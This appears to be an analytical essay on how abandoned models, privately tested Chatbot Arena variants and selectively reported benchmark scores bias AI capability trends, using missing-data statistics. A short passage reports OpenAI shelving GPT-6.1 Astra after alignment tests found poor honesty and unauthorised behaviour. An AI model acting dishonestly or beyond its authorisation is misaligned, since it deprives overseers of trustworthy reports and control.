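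Missing at random fails for abandoned models because a developer's history reveals its general level but not the luck of one training run. In the hockey simulation, players left mainly because of a stable trait that their observed seasons revealed. But developers drop individual models while staying in business, so whether they drop a model depends mostly on how it compares with what they expected of it.

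Suppose that, based on its past models, a developer's next generation is expected to score 70. Individual models' scores vary around 70 with a standard deviation of 5, and the developer abandons any model that scores below 65. The abandoned models, about 16 percent of the total, average 62.4, and the published ones average 71.4. An analyst who knows the developer and the year, and assumes the missing scores are missing at random, would fill the gaps with draws that average 71.4, which is nine points too high. The estimated average over all models would then be 71.4, when the true average is 70.

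An error of 1.4 points is modest, and it doesn't distort the trend if it stays constant. But suppose competition grows and the developer begins to abandon every model that scores below 70, the expected score. It then abandons half its models, the published ones average 74.0, and the error grows to 4.0 points. The published average has risen by 2.6 points, though the models the developer trains have not changed.

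Llama 4 Behemoth is a partial exception, because it had public scores before Meta gave up on releasing it as planned. Meta announced it in April 2025 as the largest Llama 4 model, while it was still training, and reported scores of 95.0 on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 and 73.7 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In May, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed the release because engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly and staff doubted that the gains over earlier versions justified a release. By July, according to the New York Times, Meta had finished training the model but held it back because of poor internal performance, and was discussing whether to abandon it.

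Meta published some scores for Behemoth, but they belong to an unfinished version that it chose to advertise. If the finished model disappointed Meta on other tests, those scores are unlikely to show it. An imputation model that started from 95.0 and 73.7 would presumably fill in strong results on the other tests.

### Developers decide on the results they withhold

The early-career rule that Nguyen and Matthews simulated was missing at random (MAR) because the seasons that led to players losing their places stayed in the data. Behemoth's published scores looked competitive, but its internal scores apparently did not. A developer could have released one model and abandoned another with the same public results because of tests that only the developer saw. The abandoned model's missing scores are then missing not at random (MNAR) by definition, and a better imputation model for the public scores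 cannot correct for this.

Whether GPT-6.1 Astra's results are missing at random depends on which result the analyst wants. OpenAI stopped the release over alignment tests, which measure how closely a model does what people want. If an analyst tracks honesty across model generations, the dropout is missing not at random (MNAR), because a model is missing due to its poor honesty scores. The published results then make models look more honest than they would if abandoned models were included.

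The same dropout biases average capability only to the extent that alignment and capability are correlated. Suppose a developer drops models whose alignment score is more than one standard deviation below average. The dropped models are on average about 1.5 standard deviations worse on alignment. If alignment and capability have a correlation of −0.4 within a generation, the dropped models average about 0.6 standard deviations better on capability. If the correlation is zero, they are no different on average, and dropping them does not bias the capability average. If it is positive, they are worse on capability.

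Agents may show a negative correlation, because the persistence that OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour probably also helps a model finish long tasks. But one model cannot establish a correlation, and sloppy training might instead make a model both less honest and less able.

Some decisions to drop a model have little to do with either. In 2023 The Information reported that OpenAI had dropped its Arrakis model because it ran less efficiently than hoped. If running cost is nearly unrelated to benchmark scores, the missing results would do no harm, but the costly models might also be the large and capable ones. An outsider who doesn't know why a model was dropped can't tell which case applies. Developers rarely give reasons, and Zeff calls the GPT-6.1 decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

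### Does an abandoned model have a score?

Imputation assumes there is a value to estimate. That assumption is a little odd for a batter who retired at 34, since his performance at 38 is only what he might have done if he had kept playing. Developers do have some of the missing AI results, however, but haven't published them.

OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra and knew the results well enough to compare the model with its predecessor, but it has not published some of the scores. These scores are missing in the ordinary sense, because the values exist and disclosing them would fill the gap.

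Other scores are missing only because nobody ran the test. The New York Times reported that the teams working on Meta's Behemoth stopped running new tests on it after the company set up a new research group in mid-2025. Behemoth therefore has no results on later benchmarks. Someone with the saved weights could still run them and get a fairly definite score, though it would vary with the tools and computing power allowed. Imputing such a score is reasonable in principle, like imputing the blood pressure of a patient who missed an appointment.

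Some models never finish training. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026 and said it would resume only with additional safeguards, according to NPR. If a developer never resumes such a run, the half-trained model can still be scored, but a trend of finished models needs the score it would have reached after full training. That score depends on how much longer the developer would have trained the model, on what data, and with what later adjustments, and the developer may not have decided these things.

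Clinical trials have the same problem when patients die. The International Council for Harmonisation's 2019 guideline for drug regulators, E9(R1), distinguishes between data that would be meaningful but were not collected and data that do not exist. A patient in an arthritis trial who skips a visit still had some level of pain that day, but after a patient dies there is no pain level for imputation to estimate. Researchers usually respond by changing the question, for instance by measuring pain only while patients are alive or by counting death itself as a bad outcome.

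Both remedies also apply to abandoned models. An analyst can restrict the average trend to models that finished training and report the number of unfinished runs separately. If the question is how often a developer's large investments pay off, she can instead count an unfinished run as a failure. She should not give every cancelled run an imputed benchmark score and call the result the average capability of all models, because that average would depend on an imaginary training plan.

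Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, exists even for runs that stop early, because the first stage of training consists of reducing it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve over time, after OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published OpenAI's, going back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that labs rarely share such data. Loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn, among other things, to write code and to be honest, so it could reveal little about the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

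### Which trend does the absence distort?

The reason for stopping largely determines whether the average trend or the frontier trend is at risk.

| Why the developer held the model back | Published average | Public frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Its scores were too weak | Too high | Unaffected |
| It behaved unsafely | Depends on whether unsafe models are also more capable | Too low if it beat every public model |
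| It was capable enough to need stronger safeguards | Probably too low until release | Too low until release, if it led |
| It cost too much to run | Unclear | Too low if it beat every public model |
| The developer kept it for its own research | Probably too low | Too low while it stays ahead |

Behemoth belongs in the top row. Even its advertised score on GPQA Diamond was not a record, because Google had reported a score ten points higher, 84.0, for Gemini 2.5 Pro the month before. Including Behemoth therefore does not change the frontier on that benchmark.

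GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, was in the middle row during the summer of 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on August 7 that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, and it expanded its safety testing. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met that threshold, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model at that level and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI released it later that month. For at least three and a half weeks, then, the model was missing from the public record because it was so strong, whereas an ageing batter goes missing because his performance has declined.

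Delays of this kind affect the frontier in a way that is easy to calculate. Let F(t) be the true frontier at time t, and suppose the public sees each advance after a delay of L(t). The public frontier is F(t − L(t)). If the true frontier rises at a steady rate s, the public one rises at

s × (1 − L′)

where L′ is the rate at which the delay itself is growing. With s at 12 points a year and a constant delay of two months, the public frontier is always two points too low but has the right slope. If the delay grows from two months to five over a year, L′ is 0.25 and the public frontier rises by only nine points. Safety reviews that take longer each year would therefore look like a slowdown in capability.

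A model that is never released has a more limited effect, because a stronger successor soon enters the record. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October 2026 but was shelved, and in November OpenAI released a new flagship, described in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If GPT-6.2 Astra is at least as capable as the shelved model, omitting GPT-6.1 Astra made the recorded frontier too low for only a month or two.

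Models that a developer keeps for its own use could open a longer gap. If such a model solved a famous open problem in mathematics, the proof would be strong evidence of its ability, but outsiders couldn't convert it into a benchmark score and would struggle to know whether a public model could have done the same with equal time and computing power. OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as its first "externally released" model (a phrase Mowshowitz quotes) to reach its High threshold for AI self-improvement, which leaves open the possibility that an earlier internal model had reached it.

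If the scores are accurate, missing models can only make the public frontier too low, because the best published model cannot be better than the best model overall. The public frontier's slope will be too shallow if the gap between the public and true frontiers is growing, and too steep if it is shrinking.

The average has no such guarantee, because weak and strong models are missing at the same time. Suppose 80 percent of a year's unreported models average ten points below the published ones, and the other 20 percent average fifteen points above. Delta is then 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15, or 5 points, and the published average is too high. If strong models make up 40 percent of the unreported a few years later, delta is zero. At 50 percent it is −2.5, and the published average is too low. If the share of models with reported results stayed constant, the published trend over those years would be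 too shallow, and subtracting the original five-point delta from every year would not correct the slope.

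## Private variants and retired models on Chatbot Arena

Scores are partly luck, so a developer that tests many versions of a model and publishes the highest score will tend to publish a lucky one. This can make the public frontier look too high, whereas if scores were accurate, hidden models could only make it look too low. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena, is the best place to study this effect because developers have tested dozens of private variants there, and it is fairly easy to calculate how much picking the best one inflates the score.

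### How votes become ratings

A visitor to the Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Each contest of this kind is a battle. Counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents, so the Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model, a method also common in sports rankings. It gives each model i a strength β_i and assumes that

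P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i))

The Arena finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable and converts them to a friendlier scale:

rating = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β

A model rated 100 points above its opponent should win 64 percent of their battles. Win probabilities depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 50 points to every model's rating would not change them.

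Votes are noisy, so a rating has a margin of error. For evenly matched models, the standard error after n votes is about 347/√n points, which is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes and 11.0 after 1,000.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) lists the assumptions behind these ratings. Strength must be transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C. Battles must link every model to every other, at least through common opponents. The battles must also be an unbiased sample, so that a rating is a typical measurement of the model and not an unusually good one. A developer that publishes the best of several ratings breaks this last assumption even if every vote was honest.

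### 27 variants before Llama 4

Singh and colleagues combined data on 2 million battles with leaderboard records for 243 public models from 42 providers. The Arena removes private variants from the data it releases, so the researchers also collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025. In these battles, they asked each anonymous model to identify itself. They traced 64 private models to ten providers and could not identify another 14.

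Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard leading up to the release of Llama 4, and Google had ten. Counting the Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks, Meta had 43. These figures are approximate because a model's answer about its own identity can be wrong, and some of the Arena's own experimental systems gave their identity as ChatGPT. The sample may also have missed variants. Meta's 27 could have included candidates for more than one Llama 4 model, in which case fewer competed for any single release.

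Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the Arena. That gave them an interest in the outcome but also let them run two live experiments in March 2025. They submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the Arena, and two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B.

| Submission | Lower score | Higher score | Models ranked in between |
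|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies, 8B | 1052 (±21/22) | 1069 (±19/23) | 4 |
| Different variants, 32B | 1059 (±18/23) | 1097 (±29/25) | 9 |

If these are 95 percent intervals, the 17-point gap between the identical copies has a standard error of about 15 points. Identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time, so the result is unremarkable. LMArena, as the platform was called in 2025, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two intervals overlap and that the gap is ordinary statistical noise.

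They are right about the noise, but a developer can exploit ordinary noise by publishing the score of 1069 and withholding the 1052. With intervals this wide, publishing only the higher-scoring of two identical copies gains about six points on average.

The 38-point gap between the 32B variants is harder to attribute to chance. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3 percent of the time, so voters probably did prefer one variant to the other. But Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as the highest and lowest they obtained, so a typical gap may be smaller.

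### Which simulated lift stands?

Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from testing more variants, because results from two submissions don't show much about the effect of submitting 27. Their May 2025 text reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in a summary box, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text and an appendix. These figures can't both come from the same simulation, because testing more variants should raise the expected maximum score.

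The figure of 50 points from 20 variants is the one to rely on, because it is fully described. The 100 looks like a leftover from an earlier version that the Arena's operators had criticised. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, they complained that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve of arbitrary width and never used the Bradley-Terry model. The May text instead describes simulated battles and ratings fitted to them. The abstract of the version for NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, is also titled *The Leaderboard Illusion* and keeps the 27 variants, but gives no figure for the lift.

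Even the lower figure depends heavily on how much the simulated variants differed. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies that their measured scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points. The older figure would require a standard deviation of about 65 points.

### How much of the lift is false?

Suppose a developer tests k independent variants with an average true rating of μ. Variant i gets the score

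X_i = μ + δ_i + ε_i

where δ_i is the real difference between this variant and the average, with standard deviation t, and ε_i is luck in the votes, with standard deviation s. If both follow a normal distribution, the scores have a standard deviation of √(t² + s²).

Let e(k) be the average value of the largest of k random draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The published score, which is the highest of the k, then exceeds μ on average by

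lift = e(k) × √(t² + s²)

Some of this lift is real, because a variant with a high score is probably better than average as well as lucky. For normal variables, a fraction t² / (t² + s²) of a variant's lead over μ is real on average, and the remaining s² / (t² + s²) is luck. The baseball imputation shrank a player's past results in the same way.

With t and s both at 10 points, √(t² + s²) is 14.1 and exactly half the lift is false:

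| Variants tested (k) | e(k) | Lift in points | False part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 16.4 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 21.8 | 10.9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 28.3 | 14.1 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 31.8 | 15.9 |

A developer with 27 such variants would publish a score 28 points above the variants' average, but the model it released would really be 14 points above that average.

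Luck also leads the developer to pass over better variants. The best of the 27 would truly be 20 points above average, since e(27) × 10 is 20, but the developer can't tell which one it is. The published score therefore overstates the released model by 14 points but the best variant by only eight, which is the relevant error for the frontier trend.

This calculation settles much of the dispute. Singh and colleagues calculate the lift for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, so t is zero and all of the lift is false. They get 17.7 points, using √(2 ln k) in place of e(k). That approximation is too high when k is 50, and the exact e(50) gives 14.3. LMArena's own simulation gave about 11. The two sides therefore differ by only a few points on how much luck can add.

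Singh and colleagues and the Arena's operators mainly disagree about variants that differ in quality. Singh and colleagues give an example in which t is 20 points and estimate the gain from 50 variants at about 56 points. The exact formula gives 47, of which only about four are false. More real variety increases the total gain but shrinks the false part, because the top-scoring variant is more often better than the others. Singh and colleagues call the whole gain bias and stress that it persists however many votes the Arena collects. The operators reply that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

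Which of them is right depends on what the score is for. The score overestimates the average variant by the full 47 points. Comparisons between developers are also unfair if one tests 50 variants and another tests only one. But only the four points should matter to someone who wants to know how good the released model is.

### When the tested variant is not the released one

The part of the score increase that reflects real improvement is specific to the variant that achieved the score. If the developer releases a different variant, the public gets little or none of that improvement.

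This happened with Llama 4. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the Arena said that the Llama 4 Maverick on its leaderboard was a version Meta had customised to optimise for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer. The Arena then added the version Meta had released publicly. A frontier trend that included the first score would have attributed the customised version's rating to the public model.

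*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Choosing the best variant for each benchmark is worse than choosing one variant overall, because each score may be accurate for some variant, but no single model has all of them. An index that averages these scores therefore doesn't measure any actual model.

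Even when the right variant is released to the public, its advantage on the Arena may not carry over to other tasks. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, taking 0, 30 and 70 percent of the training examples from Arena battles. Between the 0 and 70 percent versions, the win rate against a fixed opponent on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5 to 65.9 percent.

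LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so its results don't show what would happen on the live leaderboard. This is a fair objection to using the experiment to estimate the size of the effect, but the experiment still gives some reason to think t includes differences in how well variants suit Arena users, as well as differences in general capability.

### When does picking the winner change the trend?

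If k, t and s stay the same, the lift is constant and doesn't change the slope. Suppose the average variant improves by 40 points a year, and t and s are both 10. A developer that always tests 27 variants publishes scores 28 points above the average variant, but those scores still rise by 40 points a year.

Suppose the developer tests five variants in the first year and 27 two years later. The lift grows from 1.16 to 2.00 standard deviations, or by 0.42 a year. One standard deviation is 14.1 points, so this adds about six points a year to the measured frontier, and the measured trend is 46 points a year instead of 40. Half of the extra six points is luck, and the other half is a real improvement in the released models that comes from choosing among more variants, not from better training.

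This effect weakens as k grows. Going from one variant to two adds 0.56 standard deviations, while going from 27 to 54 adds only about 0.28. A developer that wanted to steepen its trend by the same amount every year would soon need an impractical number of variants.

The number of votes can change the slope too. The Arena used to wait for 2,000 votes before announcing the score of a model it had tested before release. It now requires at least 1,000, though it typically collects more. With 27 variants and t at 10, cutting the votes from 2,000 to 1,000 raises the false part of the lift from about 9.5 points to 16, even though the models and k stay the same.

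It is unclear how k has changed over time. The count by Singh and colleagues covers only three months, which included the run-up to a major release by Meta. They also cite signs that the practice began earlier. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and a different Google model took the lead on the 21st. Developers rarely produce a new model in a week, so Google had probably been testing several versions at once. But this doesn't provide a value of k for any year, and a trend correction needs one for every year.

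Votes collected after release gradually remove the false part of a winning variant's score. If the variant won on n votes and then collects m more, the false part, which came from luck, shrinks to n / (n + m) of its original size. In the example where t and s are both 10, each variant has about 1,200 votes, so 2,000 fresh votes shrink the 14 false points to about five. If the Arena used only the fresh votes, the false part would average zero immediately.

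A researcher building a frontier trend should therefore use ratings that include many votes cast after release. Scores copied from launch announcements still contain all of the luck, as do the ratings of models that leave the Arena before collecting many new votes.

### 205 retired models

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the Arena's 243 public models averaged ten battles or fewer between 3 March and 23 April 2025. They call these models silently deprecated because the Arena had nearly stopped sampling them and had not told their developers. The Arena's public code listed only 47 models as deprecated. The two groups must overlap, since they add up to more than 243.

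The Arena had retired a somewhat larger share of open models than of proprietary ones. Counting both official and silent removals, it had retired 80 percent of proprietary models, 87.8 percent of open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) and 89 percent of open-source models. Private testing probably contributed, because the Arena gave extra battles to new models, including private variants. Daily votes were limited, so this left fewer for older public models.

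Retired models are easier to deal with than abandoned ones, because their old battles stay in the record and the stated rule for removing them used mostly public information. The Arena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models, or if more than three providers offered strictly better models at the same price or less. If the Arena had followed this rule exactly, the battles missing after retirement would be roughly missing at random, because the observed ratings, dates and prices would explain which models were absent. Singh and colleagues report that some silently retired models didn't meet the criteria, so the real rule is less clear.

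Even when data are missing at random, conclusions can be wrong if the statistical model of the scores is wrong. The Bradley-Terry model gives each AI model one fixed strength, but the questions on the Arena keep changing. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1 percent of the total in April 2023 to 15.7 percent in December 2024. An AI model that leaves early keeps a rating based on the old questions.

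Singh and colleagues simulated a model's retirement using four models, A to D, and two kinds of task. D was weak on the first kind, losing to B 90 percent of the time, but strong on the second, where it beat B 80 percent of the time and C 90 percent of the time. The first 1,000 battles were mostly of the first kind and the next 1,000 mostly of the second. When all four models stayed to the end, the ratings reflected their results on both kinds of task. When D left after the first 1,000 battles, A and D ranked too low and B and C ranked too high.

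The win rates explain why. D was strong on the new tasks but never competed on them, so B and C did not have to face a strong opponent. A would have beaten D in 80 percent of their later battles, and its rating did not include those wins. One model's departure can therefore distort the ratings of the models that stay. The distortion may be smaller on the real Arena, since a reversal as complete as D's is probably rare.

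Retirement can also leave fewer battles connecting old models to new ones. A Bradley-Terry fit can't compare two groups of models if they never played each other or if one group won every battle between them. In a second simulation, with seven models, a full network of battles gave the correct order, while a network with few links misplaced four of the models. Singh and colleagues show that so many removals make a split in the real network more likely, but not that one has happened.

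Weak links between models would make a long-term trend imprecise well before the network became disconnected. Suppose an old model and a new one never battled each other and are connected only by a chain of ten pairs of evenly matched models, each with 1,000 battles. Each link adds a standard error of 11 points, and the ten errors combine to about 35. The real network has many parallel paths, so its errors should be smaller. But votes between current models do little to reduce them. Reducing them takes battles between models of different generations, which end when the older models are retired.

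Changes in the prompts could bias the trend in either direction. Progress looks faster than it was if retired models would do better on today's prompts than their ratings suggest, and slower if they would do worse. The Arena could find out which by briefly bringing back a few retired models, if someone can still run them.

### What the operators changed

The operators rejected most of the criticism. In their first reply, quoted by The Decoder, they argued that if testing helps developers satisfy millions of people, "that's a positive thing". In the longer response, LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that the rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

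Singh and colleagues learned of private testing only in conversations with the organisers in late 2024, and they found no private variants from academic laboratories. Although the rule was public, it may have benefited mainly the developers who knew how to use it. Whether access was fair hardly matters for the trend, because the lift in scores depends on how many variants developers tested.

Singh and colleagues asked for a ban on withdrawing scores, a cap on private variants (they suggested three at a time), equal retirement rates for open and proprietary models, fairer sampling, and a full list of removed models. In 2025 Arena's operators promised to identify retired models clearly and, if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, to mark the model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes.

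The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dates from April 2026 and retains both promises in some form. The Arena lists all retired models publicly. If it tested a model before release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive, regardless of how many variants it tested. The policy no longer specifies how many votes are enough. It also directly addresses the Llama 4 problem by requiring a developer that releases a model early through the Arena to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, the Arena removes the score until it can retest the model.

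The Arena now also reweights battles so that ratings don't depend on how often it samples each pair of models. This should help with uneven sampling among the models on the leaderboard, but it can't correct for how developers chose which models to list. If a developer listed only the luckiest of 27 variants, reweighting that variant's battles does not recover the other 26 scores.

The policy sets no fixed cap on private variants, and developers may withdraw an unreleased model before testing ends, but once the Arena starts testing a public model, it will finish and publish the score. The Arena shares the results of private tests only with the developer, so outsiders still don't know k, t or the scores of the losing variants. They can calculate s from the number of votes and try different values for the rest, or use the formula to find how many hidden variants there could be before a claimed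 lead no longer holds. The Arena gives every anonymous model its own label, so it could publish k for each release without revealing any private scores.

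## Benchmark scores missing from published reports and capability indices

The Arena compares models through one continuous contest, but most benchmarks are useful for only a few years because new models soon score close to 100 percent on them. Measuring a long-term trend therefore requires combining many benchmarks. A capability index uses scores from many tests to estimate models' abilities on a single scale, but the published scores for any given model cover only a few of those tests.

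### Estimating ability from a fifth of the scores

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind describe the score of model m on benchmark b with one equation:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent.

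Leaving out a low score on a hard benchmark raises a model's capability estimate only if the score is lower than the model's other results predict. For example, if one benchmark has difficulty 1.0 and another has difficulty 2.2, both with a slope of 2, a model with capability 1.6 should score 77 percent on the first and 23 percent on the second. Either score alone gives an estimate of 1.6, so the developer gains nothing in the index by hiding the lower one. If the model instead scored 15 percent on the harder benchmark, the best fit to both scores would be a capability of about 1.5, and hiding the 15 percent would raise the estimate to 1.6.

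Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about 19 percent of the 6,802 possible cells. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise

Σ_observed [score − σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))]² + a small penalty on large values

The sum covers only the cells with scores, and no term describes why the others are blank, so the fit treats the gaps as ignorable. Filling the 5,478 blank cells with the equation's own predictions and refitting would not change the estimates because, as with the hockey data, the added terms are all zero at the parameter values already fitted.

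On the resulting scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year from 2023 onwards, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. One year's progress roughly equals the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Including the much sparser data from before 2023 lowers the rate to 0.42.

The equation's predictions are typically off by about ten percentage points. If one developer published only the scores that beat the prediction, its results would average about eight points too high. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, near the middle of the curve, that would raise a model by 0.16 units on this scale, or three and a half months of frontier progress. But if every developer did the same on every benchmark, the benchmarks would look easier and the models' relative positions would hardly change. Selective publication would distort the trend only if developers became more or less selective over the years.

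### A test for selective reporting

Ho and colleagues looked for signs of gaming or selective reporting by comparing benchmarks on which at least one of eight leading developers had publicly reported a result with benchmarks on which none had. If developers train for the benchmarks they report, or report only favorable results, models should look more capable on the reported benchmarks. To keep the difficulty similar, the researchers used only benchmarks from 2024 or later. This left nine reported benchmarks, which they compared with the ten best-covered unreported ones.

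Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. Ho and colleagues equate this with a sixth of a year of progress, but at 0.55 units a year it is more than a fifth, or about two and a half months. To test whether chance could explain the gap, they also split the benchmarks at random, 100 times for each choice of reference benchmark. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, meaning random splits produced a gap at least as large in 10 to 37 percent of cases.

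With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss a bias that matters. The average p-value was 0.22. If the random gaps follow a bell curve around zero, the observed gap would have needed to reach roughly 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress, to be statistically significant.

The test is also better suited to detecting models trained for a benchmark than to detecting withheld scores. Epoch AI ran three of the nine reported benchmarks itself (FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified), so developers did not decide whether those results appeared. A benchmark also counts as reported if any of the eight developers ever published a score on it, so the test cannot detect a developer publishing its score for one model and withholding it for the next.

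Even if the 0.12 were exact, it would measure a difference in level, not in slope. If the whole gap built up over two years, it added 0.06 a year, and the true trend was 0.49, which is still inside the published interval. Whether to include data from before 2023 matters more.

A reporting bias of this size also couldn't explain the acceleration Ho and colleagues found, in which the frontier trend rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in the spring of 2024. Increasingly selective reporting would have had to add 0.34 units every year, nearly three times the gap in their test. But the test compares two sets of scores for the same models, so it contains no information about models that are missing altogether.

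In the same paper, Ho and colleagues also checked the trend by dropping a random selection of benchmarks and refitting the index, which they did 100 times. The median slope was 0.54 units a year, and 95 percent of the slopes fell between 0.43 and 0.64. This is good evidence that the trend doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. But random deletion imitates only gaps that are missing completely at random (MCAR). If developers had withheld their disappointing scores, all 100 versions would have lacked those scores, and the slopes would have been similar but shared the same error.

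### Epoch's own tests and the current index

Epoch AI maintains a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges in its FAQ that developers may cherry-pick the scores they report. To address this, it runs some benchmarks itself and takes other scores from independent leaderboards, since both Epoch AI and the leaderboards report results whether they are good or bad.

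This is a good answer for recent public models on benchmarks that Epoch or a leaderboard runs. It is weaker for earlier years, because Epoch took the scores on some older benchmarks from developers' own model cards and technical reports.

A model's score can vary widely depending on who reports it. Anthropic reported 65 percent on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI averaged 55 percent over 16 runs of the same test. Epoch attributes the difference to test settings. If every score on a benchmark were ten points too high, the index would rate the benchmark as easier and little harm would follow. But if the older models' scores came from developers and the newer models' scores from neutral testers, progress would look too slow.

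Independent testers still choose which models to test. Epoch can't run its own benchmarks on models that developers use only internally, and it gives priority to leading releases from the main laboratories. In a discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a team member said that coverage of smaller models was "spottier" as a result. These priorities suit a frontier trend but make the index a poor basis for an average trend, even among released models.

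Since the 2025 paper, Epoch AI has switched to a Bayesian model, according to its current methodology page. This gives a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope, and Epoch publishes a 90 percent interval for every AI model. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The equation for the expected score hasn't changed, and the only data are the available scores, so the method still treats the gaps as ignorable. The interval reflects how noisy and how few the scores are, but not how they were chosen. A developer that published more cherry-picked scores would probably get a narrower interval around an inflated estimate.

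A model now needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent to enter the index. A very weak model may score below 10 percent on almost every modern test and never qualify, however many results it has. Excluding such models has little effect on the frontier, but it raises the average of the models that remain.

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which tracks quality-adjusted prices for AI services, comes closer to multiple imputation. It estimates one capability number for each model from all available scores, then repeatedly draws plausible values for that number. It calculates the price index once for each draw and pools the results with Rubin's rules.

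The main version also pulls the least precise capability estimates towards the average of models first priced in the same month. This in effect assumes that a model with few scores resembles its better-documented contemporaries, which is reasonable if scores are missing because nobody ran the tests, but not if the developer withheld bad results.

### Predicting the blank scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos predict missing benchmark scores rather than summarising the existing ones in an index. They kept only the models in their raw collection with at least 15 scores and the benchmarks with at least eight. This left 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, which cover 23.3 percent of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

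They found that the table is close to rank 2. In a table of exactly rank 2, every model has two numbers, every benchmark has two numbers, and multiplying the matching pairs and adding the products gives every score. Their predictor, BenchPress, first stretches the percentage scale near 0 and 100, then adds four parts:

predicted score = overall level + model effect + benchmark effect + (u_1 × v_1 + u_2 × v_2)

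The u's are specific to the model and the v's to the benchmark. The main pattern in the completed table is general ability. A second pattern separates tasks, with coding and long documents towards one end and competition mathematics and web search by agents towards the other.

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid scores and predicted them with different numbers of patterns, two patterns gave the smallest error. They also looked at blocks of the table with no missing scores. Two patterns accounted for 97.6 percent of the variation in the block of 42 models and four benchmarks, and 95.9 percent in the block with the most benchmarks, 13, but only six models. The 95.9 percent is weaker evidence than it seems, because six models can't show more than five patterns once the benchmark averages are removed.

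A second pattern could help correct for one kind of selective reporting. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified than their single capability number predicted, and that several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. If a developer publishes mostly coding scores for such a model, a one-number index will rate it too highly. A predictor that also has a number for the kind of task can allow for this if the developer has published at least a few scores on tasks the model is weaker at.

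BenchPress had a median error of 4.6 points in a test that hid half of each model's known scores. When two models' true scores were at least five points apart, the two were in the right order in the completed table 92.1 percent of the time.

A harder test predicted scores for 27 newer models, using patterns learned only from models released before each one. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score per new model, 4.8 with five, and 2.6 with ten. This improvement is exaggerated because the median includes each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. For a model with 25 scores, revealing ten makes 40 percent of the errors zero.

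Predictions were also less accurate for weaker models, for models with few known scores and for benchmarks on which few models had been tested. Most of the scores that are actually missing fall into these categories. The filter had already removed more than half of the models in the raw collection, so the 4.6-point figure applies to the better-documented part of the record.

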